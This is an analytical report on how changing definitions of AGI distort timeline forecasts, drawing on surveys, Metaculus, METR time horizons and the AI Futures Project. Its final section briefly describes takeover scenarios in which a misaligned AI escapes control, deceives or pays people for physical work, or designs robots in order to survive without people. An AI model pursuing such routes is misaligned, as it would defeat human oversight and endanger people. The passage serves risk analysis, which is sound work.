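Adamczewski proposes combining the two questions, which gives a median of 2073. He argues that most people will remember only one number, so it should reflect both sets of answers. This stops readers from picking the date they like, but hardly anyone would defend 2073 as a forecast of anything, since it lies between two answers that ought to be the same. His other suggestion seems better. He would give a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

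Definitions can also change when people retell the results. In reporting the 69-year gap, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as AI that can do "most human professions", and do them "at least as well" as a typical person. The survey's respondents saw a definition that is much harder to meet, with "every task" instead of "most human professions" and "better and more cheaply" instead of "at least as well". A long gap between the easier definition and full automation would seem reasonable, so the substitution makes the result look less strange than it is.

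According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019 and changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. The follow-up's forecast dates therefore can't be plotted directly between the 2016 and 2022 results.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, again with nearly identical questions. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but as of May 2026 the AI Impacts blog had no post reporting them. The latest published answers are therefore from October 2023, and people still quote the 2047 forecast when discussing models that the respondents had never seen.

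### A panel that votes on whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent forecasts from a smaller panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics, answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), while the AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes.

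The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That limit doesn't appear to include the cost of checking the system's work, which on GDPval was far higher than the cost of the AI.

If AGI arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's own article on these results contains two versions of the threshold. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is stricter in one respect, because it compares the system with the top human rather than someone at the 90th percentile. It is looser in two others, because it leaves out the cost limit and requires "the vast majority"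 of tasks overall rather than 90% of the tasks in every occupation.

A majority of the panel will decide whether AGI exists, so the question can have a definite answer without anyone testing an AI in hundreds of occupations. But respondents are therefore predicting how the panel will vote. Panelists might take years to accept that a system qualifies, or they might accept it early because everyone else has started calling it AGI. By 2050, many of the panelists will presumably be different people.

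A forecast of how a panel will vote is easily mistaken for the probability of an event, as happened with an earlier question. In 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, reported the average expert's answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that rapid progress would happen.

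The share of votes a scenario is expected to get is different from the probability that it will get a majority. Suppose every expert is certain that 23 out of 100 panelists will choose "rapid" and the other 77 "moderate". Each expert should answer 23%, although they all think there is no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". After criticism from a forum user called titotal and others, the institute corrected the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

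Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but calling this much progress slow may have encouraged them to expect more. The results can't show how many people would have chosen a scenario in which AI hardly improved.

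### Metaculus' two questions

Metaculus has separate questions about a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the question Alexander described, opened in January 2020. It requires one system to pass several older tests, none of which needs a body. The tests include answering at least 90% of a set of Winograd schemas correctly and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

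The stronger question requires a system to hold a conversation with hostile judges, pass an exam, solve programming problems and complete one physical task, assembling a model car. The car is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent, and one successful demonstration is enough. The question can also resolve without a full demonstration if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria, or if the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote that it does.

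Metaculus has edited those criteria since forecasting began. It gives the opening date as 23 August 2020, but the criteria specify a "circa-2021" model car. The exam comes from a paper published in September 2020 and the programming problems from one published in 2021, so Metaculus must have added these requirements later.

At least one edit to the Metaculus criteria made the threshold easier to meet. An older copy on the prediction market Manifold requires an average of 90% on the exam and at least 75% in every subject. The text saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that the 75% minimum was gone by March 2026. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would fail the exam requirement under the older wording and pass it under the newer one. This probably had little effect on the median date, since the car and the hostile judges look like bigger obstacles than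 one weak exam subject. Still, Metaculus plots forecasts made under different criteria on a single graph.

The community's median dates have moved as follows:

| When | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
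| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The median date for the stronger question became more than three years later during 2025, then returned to its earlier value. As of December 2026, it is 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters. The weaker question's median changed much less, so the gap between the two fell from about six years in October 2025 to about three in the later 2026 figures. A journalist reporting when Metaculus forecasters expect AGI could have quoted either question, and that choice would have affected the date more than any news about AI over the period.

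### Why the question with a robot has an earlier date

The institute's question, which excludes physical work, has a median of 2050, while the Metaculus question that requires a robot has a median of 2030. This is the reverse of the expected order, because removing physical work from a definition should make AGI arrive sooner.

| Question | Who answered | Physical work | Cost limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
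| HLMI | Published AI researchers, 2023 | Included in "every task" | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| FAOL | Published AI researchers, 2023 | Included in "all occupations" | Cheaper than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Invited experts, 2026 | Excluded | Five times human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus' stronger question | Website users, December 2026 | One model car | None | April 2030 |

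Much of the 20-year difference comes from the other requirements. Building one model car demonstrates very little of a mechanic's work. The institute's AGI has to beat excellent professionals in every non-physical occupation, so an AI could pass all four Metaculus tests and still fall short as a tax adviser. An AI could also meet the institute's definition without being able to build the model car. Meeting one threshold doesn't guarantee meeting the other, so the two dates don't contradict each other, unlike the dates for HLMI and FAOL.

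Metaculus also has no cost limit, so a company could spend millions of dollars on a single demonstration. The institute requires a product that people can buy and that a majority of a panel accepts as AGI. The institute's cost limit may not cause much delay for routine work, because GPT-5's work on GDPval was so much cheaper than an expert's that its price could rise enormously before reaching the limit. The limit matters more for difficult projects on which an AI might run for weeks. Persuading the panel could add years regardless of the price.

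Forecasts can also vary with who answers, even when the wording is the same. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals, who expected HLMI by 2040, seven years before the AI Impacts median.

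Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in forecasting it. Differences as large as those surveys found could account for several of the 20 years. Forecasting skill is probably a smaller factor, since the superforecasters' date for AGI under the institute's definition is only three years earlier than the experts'.

Some Metaculus users may also be answering the headline, which mentions only a "general AI system", without paying much attention to the criteria. They have little immediate reason to be careful, because the question could stay open until 2199. The main factors users had listed on the question's page by December 2026 included funding, regulation, a war over Taiwan and the reliability of AI agents. None was about robots, model cars or exams. One factor was the forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a superhuman AI researcher.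 That is a different milestone, although such a system might speed up robotics.

This evidence is only suggestive, since a forecaster can read the criteria without commenting on them. If many users ignore the criteria, the 2030 date mostly reflects when they expect AGI by their own definitions. It could then be too early for someone who thinks the robot is the hardest part, or too late for someone who thinks a laboratory could pass all four tests next year if it tried.

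The institute's date also looks odd next to the HLMI date. It is three years later, even though HLMI is stricter about both physical work and cost. The institute's experts also answered two and a half years after the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and AI had progressed a great deal in between. The 90th-percentile standard and the panel vote might explain the later date, or the experts might be more cautious than those researchers.

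The institute could separate these explanations by randomly giving one group of its panelists the Metaculus criteria and another its own definition. Any large difference between their forecasts would then have to come from the questions, because the groups would contain similar people. Giving a third group only the headline would show how much the criteria affect the answers.

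## Separating new evidence from a changed definition

If forecasters who change their definition of AGI also give a current date for the old definition, readers can work out how much of the change in their forecast comes from news about AI and how much comes from the new wording.

### Splitting a revision in two

Let m(D, I) be the median date that a forecaster gives for definition D with information I. The forecaster starts with definition D₀ and information I₀, and some years later publishes a date for definition D₁ with information I₁. Adding and subtracting m(D₀, I₁), the date the old definition would get today, splits the change into two parts:

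m(D₁, I₁) − m(D₀, I₀) = [m(D₀, I₁) − m(D₀, I₀)] + [m(D₁, I₁) − m(D₀, I₁)]

The first bracket is the evidence effect, which is how much the forecast would have changed if the definition had stayed the same. The second is the definition effect, which is the part of the revision that comes only from changing what is being forecast.

Suppose a forecaster once predicted 2050 for AI that can do all work and now predicts 2032 for AI that can do all non-physical work. When asked again about the old definition, the forecaster says 2038. The evidence effect is 12 years (2050 to 2038) and the definition effect is 6 years (2038 to 2032). Reporting that AGI is 18 years closer would overstate the evidence effect by half.

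Changing the definition first can give a different split. If the forecaster would originally have given 2040 for non-physical work, the new definition accounts for 10 years (2050 to 2040) and the news for 8 (2040 to 2032). The two splits differ because the gap between the forecasts under the two definitions shrank from 10 years to 6, perhaps since the news was about robots. Both splits are correct, but the one that measures the news under the old definition is more useful for judging whether the original forecast was wrong.

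The evidence effect includes every change of mind that isn't due to a changed definition, even if the reason was poor. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He attributes this partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A year later, he moved his median again, partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model.

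### When the bar rises

Dropping physical work from the definition of AGI brings its arrival date closer, while a threshold that keeps rising pushes the date back. A forecaster who doesn't notice the threshold rising will expect AGI too soon.

Suppose AI's ability is 40 points short of the threshold and gains 4 points a year. A forecaster who assumes the threshold is fixed expects to wait 40 ÷ 4 = 10 years. But if the threshold rises by 2 points a year, the gap closes by only 2, and the wait is 40 ÷ (4 − 2) = 20 years.

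Ten years later, AI has gained the 40 points the forecaster predicted, but it is still 20 points short. The forecaster now expects to wait another 5 years, and after that, another 2.5. Every forecast is too early, even though the forecaster was always right about how fast AI was improving. If the threshold rose by 4 points a year, AGI would always seem ten years away.

Sarma and colleagues cite research on past predictions, which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. A rising threshold could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable. The finding comes from a small dataset, and it doesn't fit recent years well, because many forecasters' estimates of the time remaining have shrunk by much more than the time that has passed.

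### Several definitions at once

Mixing definitions can also make experts look less certain than they are. Suppose half of a panel expects AI that can do office work in 2030, and the other half expects AI that can do all work in 2050, both with a standard deviation of three years. Pooling the answers gives an average of 2040 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 10²), or about 10 years. The panel then seems very unsure about AGI, although each half is fairly confident about its own milestone and neither expects that milestone in 2040.

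Having many definitions also makes it easier to announce AGI, because an AI has to meet only one of them. Suppose four definitions have a 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% chance of being met by 2030. If these chances were independent, the chance of meeting at least one would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 65%. In practice, an AI that meets one definition is more likely to meet the others, so the chance could be as low as 30%. A sceptic, by contrast, can deny that AGI has arrived until an AI meets the hardest definition.

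### Kokotajlo's medians

Kokotajlo has an unusually long public record of forecasts. His research group, the AI Futures Project, has collected his medians back to 2018. The table gives a selection, and the last date comes from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When | What he was forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human–machine intelligence parity | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | HLMI | About 2050 |
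| November 2020 | The "point of no return" | 2030 |
| August 2021 | His "AI timelines", with no milestone named | 2029 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 |

These dates fall by more than forty years between 2018 and 2023 if treated as a single series, but the first two are rough guesses. Kokotajlo gave only a 30% chance of parity by 2040, and later a 40% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimated the medians those forecasts might imply. The second estimated median is twenty years earlier than the first, although the probabilities differ by only ten percentage points.

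His timeline shortened by another twenty years during 2020, when he switched from forecasting HLMI to forecasting the point of no return, after which people could no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come well before machines can do every task, so the change of milestone probably explains some of the drop. New evidence may explain some of it too, since OpenAI released GPT-3 that year. Measuring how much each contributed would require his HLMI forecast from November 2020, which the record doesn't contain.

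The AI Futures Project says that Kokotajlo understood the 2018 parity question to mean something like TED-AI. If he had much the same milestone in mind throughout, the changes in wording matter less. His later answers give this some support. In November 2023 he gave 2027 for the automation of remote jobs, and three months later about the same date for AGI, so he apparently saw little difference between them.

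The changes since the start of 2025 are easier to interpret, because he was forecasting AGI throughout and the group uses TED-AI as its definition of AGI. His median moved later by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, then earlier by about a year and a half by April 2026. He also gave reasons. In February 2025, for example, he cited Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work.

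Lifland's forecasts contain a misleading change in the other direction. In 2020, his median for Metaculus' "weakly general" AI was 2041. In 2021, he gave 2060 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The nineteen-year gap doesn't show how much more pessimistic he became about progress, because the two dates are for different capability thresholds. He thinks his 2020 date for AGI was probably already later than 2041.

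### A delay in the newspapers

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. He had, but by less than some of the articles implied.

The Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared the year in which *AI 2027* was set with newer forecasts. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had said when the scenario came out that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. The scenario stayed in 2027 because he still thought that year the most likely, and because "it would be annoying to change".

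His median shifted later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Going from 2027 to December 2030 looks like a delay of three to four years, but the extra year or so comes from comparing the mode of one forecast with the median of another, not from new evidence or a changed definition.

Some articles also mixed up the forecasters. The group had just published a new forecasting model, and its website displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions. Four newspapers attributed those results to Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was about four years earlier than Lifland's.

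The displayed date wasn't a median either, because the website had set every input to its median and run the model once, which can give a different date from the median forecast. Suppose a project has two parts, and each has an even chance of being finished within ten years. Setting both to their medians gives ten years for the project. But if the parts are independent, the chance that both are finished by then is only 25%, so the project's median is more than ten years.

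### METR's time horizon

Kokotajlo and Lifland have relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes, which means it had an even chance of completing tasks that take skilled people that long, not that it could work for 50 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

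METR (2026) gives the formula for a model's chance of completing a task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

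In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The ratio between the two horizons rose from 16 to 59, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

That difference can matter to a forecast. Going from a five-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours requires about five doublings, which take 2.3 years at the old rate and 1.8 at the new one. The change therefore brings the forecast date forward by almost six months.

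METR acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" but considered the new tasks an improvement. The six months are a definition effect in a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks, because the tasks are part of that milestone. A forecast of when AI will replace programmers uses the horizon only to measure progress, so the six months count as evidence if the new tasks measure progress better. The new set has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, which makes estimates for the best models more precise. However, METR has timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

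METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in March 2026, but METR found that this dropped to about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. The 12-hour figure would have dropped to 9 hours if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because the fitted curve would have been steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

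The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while the best models were passing through the easier range, but it doesn't explain the growth since then. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, a doubling time of less than four months.

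Horizons vary widely between kinds of software work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's when programming tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. On such tasks, an AI can keep testing its work until it succeeds.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at work inside AI companies and found the opposite. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 131 days, a 33-fold gap is equivalent to a delay of about 22 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

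METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid progress on tasks that a computer can check may therefore be weaker evidence about work that depends on judgment.

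### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The AI Futures Project said it made the change because it had switched to METR's new tasks, added results from newer models, and concluded that horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

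Kokotajlo reduced that requirement because he had changed his mind about what it would take to reach the milestone. The milestone itself hadn't changed, so the reduction is part of the evidence effect. It could account for roughly a third of the revision to his date, since going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his estimate of four months per doubling. The size of the requirement was also a matter of judgment. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

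In August they began using two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods. The forecasters also clarified that they are predicting what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. A government that expects to slow development down should therefore expect later dates, even if it agrees with them about the technology.

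The November revision was mainly a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. A large revision is reasonable when something a forecaster thought very unlikely seems to have happened. However, the group relied on an estimate of the speed-up, and METR considered a fairly wide range of values plausible.

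The wording varied slightly even here. In April, TED-AI had to match top experts at virtually all "cognitive tasks". The November article describes it once as AI that can automate all white-collar work and once as AI that is better than top experts at "virtually all tasks", which read literally would include physical work such as plumbing. All three descriptions were almost certainly meant to describe the same milestone, but a reader who quoted only the last would be describing a much harder one.

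In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how AI could speed up its own development, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's findings. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it. Asking him only whether his "timelines" had shortened would miss this difference.

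### How much of the shortening is real

Forecasts that kept the same wording are the best evidence that timelines haven't shortened only because definitions changed. In AI Impacts' surveys, whose questions barely changed, the median date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues find that dates have moved earlier under several definitions, in surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power. For example, they report that updating existing computing-power models with newer data moved the central estimate from around 2040 to around 2030.

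Sarma and colleagues call these methods independent, which seems too strong because forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts, as Lifland's account of 2024 illustrates. People can also reinterpret a question whose wording hasn't changed. For example, a researcher might interpret "every task" differently after using ChatGPT. Still, reinterpretation alone seems unlikely to explain a fall under so many different definitions.

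Redwood Research provides an unusually clean comparison because the milestone and deadline stayed the same, so new evidence accounts for the entire change in its analyst's forecast. The analyst had given about a 15% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. In spring 2026, he raised this to just under 30%. He had expected horizons on easily checked programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as METR's, but then saw AI complete projects that suggested a factor of about 20.

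Predictions written down in advance are also useful, and checking them doesn't always show that progress was faster than expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what happened. On the measures they could quantify, AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026. For example, the scenario's forecast for a programming benchmark was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction.

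Even this comparison depends on the averaging method, since averaging by category gives 58–66% of the predicted pace and averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%. But nobody could rewrite the predictions after seeing the results, so the slower pace in 2025 is good evidence that Kokotajlo had a reason to adopt later dates that year, although the evidence changed direction in 2026.

Most of the recent shortening of timelines therefore seems to have happened because forecasters really changed their minds about AI. The older and larger reductions, such as Kokotajlo's twenty-year revision in 2020, are harder to judge.

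### Disagreement under one definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI. The AI Futures Project is a good example. In August 2026, three of its members forecast the Automated Coder using the same definition and model, and all assuming that nobody slows AI down.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
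| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters nearly agree about the earliest plausible date, but their dates for a 90% chance are up to forty years apart. They chose different values for the model's inputs and adjusted differently for what it might have missed. Lifland and colleagues report, for instance, that people disagree strongly about how much the growth of time horizons will speed up, and a better definition of an Automated Coder wouldn't settle that.

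### Asking old and new questions together

The most direct way to measure the effect of a changed definition is to ask the old and new questions in the same survey round, each to a random half of the respondents. The difference between the two medians estimates that effect, and the change in the old question's median since the previous round estimates the effect of new evidence.

People can follow a forecast over many years if the panel gives dates for both the old and new definitions at every change. Suppose that in 2026 a panel gives 2050 for its first definition. In 2028, it gives 2044 for that definition and 2040 for a second one. In 2030, it gives 2034 for the second definition and 2030 for a third. The headline date has moved 20 years earlier. New evidence accounts for 12 of those years (2050 to 2044 and 2040 to 2034), and the two changes of definition account for the other 8 (2044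 to 2040 and 2034 to 2030).

When METR changed its tasks, it similarly published old and new horizons for the models it retested. It had also changed its testing software, and separating the two effects required running models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. METR did this for five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 and GPT-4o's fell from 9 minutes to 6, but METR concluded that the software change explained relatively little overall.

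Overlapping questions need more respondents, because each version gets only half the sample. Giving everyone both versions would avoid this, but people might then adjust their second answer to look consistent with their first. The overlap also has to happen while the old question still makes sense. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and the oldest would have needed significant changes to the testing software.

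### Making Anthropic's forecast checkable

When a forecaster hasn't given precise conditions, someone else can propose them. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, using the definition from Amodei's essay. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written around October 2025, tries to make this forecast specific enough to be proved wrong.

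Redwood infers that powerful AI would be able to do three things with little or no human help:

- carry out AI research and development at least as fast as people do
- do the remote part of scientific research at almost any company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

Redwood would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. This leaves some room for argument, since an AI might manage only the first. Redwood treats the first as the minimum, partly because AI companies' employees could check it fairly easily.

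The forecast's probability was also unclear. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but wrote in its submission to the government that powerful AI "could emerge" by then. Redwood assumed a probability of about 50%. The probability matters when judging Anthropic's forecast, because a missed date would count more against a forecaster who had said 90% than against one who had said 25%.

Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to act if the forecast were right, so Redwood also worked out earlier milestones. If powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027, AI should be making research engineers about 3 times as productive by June 2026 and 5 times by September, and doing practically all of their work by December. Redwood itself expected a speed-up of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026, and gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance. It said in advance that it would raise that chance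 to perhaps 15% if the June milestone were met.

The evidence from Anthropic suggests that Redwood's expectations for 2026 were too low. Redwood had estimated that making engineers 10 times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, the same speed-up Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. AI probably helps with other parts of research too, so a 70% speed-up doesn't require engineers to be 10 times as productive. But making engineering alone 1.75 times as fast would be far too little to explain it. On this measure, 2026 looks more like the timeline Redwood constructed for Anthropic than the one Redwood expected.

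Powerful AI may still not arrive on time. The models that couldn't design a useful test for METR in November would have to improve a great deal within months to do all of AI research. And because Redwood wrote the conditions, Anthropic could reply in July 2027 that it had meant something else.

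## How changed thresholds affect risk forecasts and safety policies

Many estimates of how dangerous AI will be start with a forecast of when it will become powerful. If the definition of "powerful" changes, the estimated danger can change even though nobody has learned anything new about it. AI companies have a similar problem with the rules they write for themselves. These rules require stronger safeguards when AI reaches certain capability thresholds, but the companies keep revising the rules.

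### Multiplying two probabilities

A simple way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by some year *t* is to multiply two probabilities:

P(catastrophe by *t*) = P(AGI by *t*) × P(catastrophe by *t*, given AGI by *t*)

The calculation works only if "AGI" means the same thing both times. Suppose an easy definition requires AI to do all office work and a hard one requires it to do all work, including physical work. A forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI meets the easy definition by 2040 and a 30% chance that it meets the hard one. Assume for now that only AI meeting the hard definition could cause a catastrophe, and that it would have a 20% chance of doing so by 2040. The risk is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

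The easy definition gives the same answer if the forecaster uses it throughout. AI meets the hard definition in half of the futures in which it meets the easy one, so the chance of catastrophe if AI meets the easy definition is 10%. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.1, which is again 6%.

| Definition used for the date | Definition used for the danger | Estimated risk by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (60%) | Easy (10%) | 6% |
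| Hard (30%) | Hard (20%) | 6% |
| Easy (60%) | Hard (20%) | 12% |
| Hard (30%) | Easy (10%) | 3% |

Mixing the definitions doubles the risk or halves it. This mistake is easy to make because the two numbers often come from different people. Someone might take the date from a forecasting website and the risk estimate from an interview with a researcher who had a much more capable machine in mind. A single forecaster can also make the mistake over time. After dropping physical work from the definition, they will probably notice that the date has moved, but they may keep quoting the same chance of catastrophe out of habit.

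The assumption that only AI meeting the hard definition is dangerous may also be wrong. Suppose that in the 30% of futures where AI meets only the easy definition, it has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. That adds 1.2 percentage points, raising the total risk from 6% to 7.2%. Multiplying the two hard-definition numbers would still give 6%, because it leaves out catastrophes caused by AI that doesn't meet the hard definition.

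### Dangers that don't depend on AGI

The formula could leave out a lot, because some dangerous abilities are quite narrow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An AI crosses one if it can significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the other if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon of that kind. An AI could cross either threshold and still give poor tax advice, so it wouldn't be AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

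People can also test such abilities without deciding what AGI is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes an assessment in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

The relevant threshold for cyberattacks depends partly on the defenders. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging AI's abilities by whether they change the balance between attackers and defenders. The same AI for finding software flaws would be much more dangerous if criminals got it a year before the people who fix the flaws than if they got it a year after.

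The ability to do AI research may matter most, since it could bring the other dangers sooner. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make sure a superhuman AI researcher has the goals they intend. They think letting a misaligned one improve AI further would leave people in an extremely bad position.

Unlike these dangers, some scenarios need physical production. An AI that tried to replace humanity, rather than influence or rob it, would need electricity, chips, and something to maintain the power stations and factories. If only people could do that work, the AI would depend on them.

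### Does leaving out physical work exaggerate the risk?

If a definition of AGI leaves out physical work, a forecast of "AGI by 2030" can exaggerate the risk to people who imagine machines that could run a country by themselves. People have more ways to respond to an AI that can do only office work. They could refuse to repair its data centres, for example, and the AI might destroy itself if it harmed the people it relied on.

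However, an AI's dependence on people for physical work may offer little protection. It could pay people to do the work, much as a company's managers can run a factory without touching a machine, or deceive them about the work's purpose. It could also help design robots. People would have to notice the danger before they could refuse to cooperate.

Excluding physical work can also make the risk look smaller. A forecaster who considers only what AI can do through a computer may overlook automated weapons or a later period when factories no longer need human workers.

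The most useful date for planning depends on the risk. The date when AI can do research is probably more useful than the date when robots can lay bricks for predicting when an AI could escape its developers' control, but the robot date matters a great deal for predicting when an AI could survive without people. If AI can do research in 2030 and robots can lay bricks in 2040, a government that plans around a single "AGI" date could prepare for loss of control ten years too late, or expect an AI that can survive without people ten years too soon.

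### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

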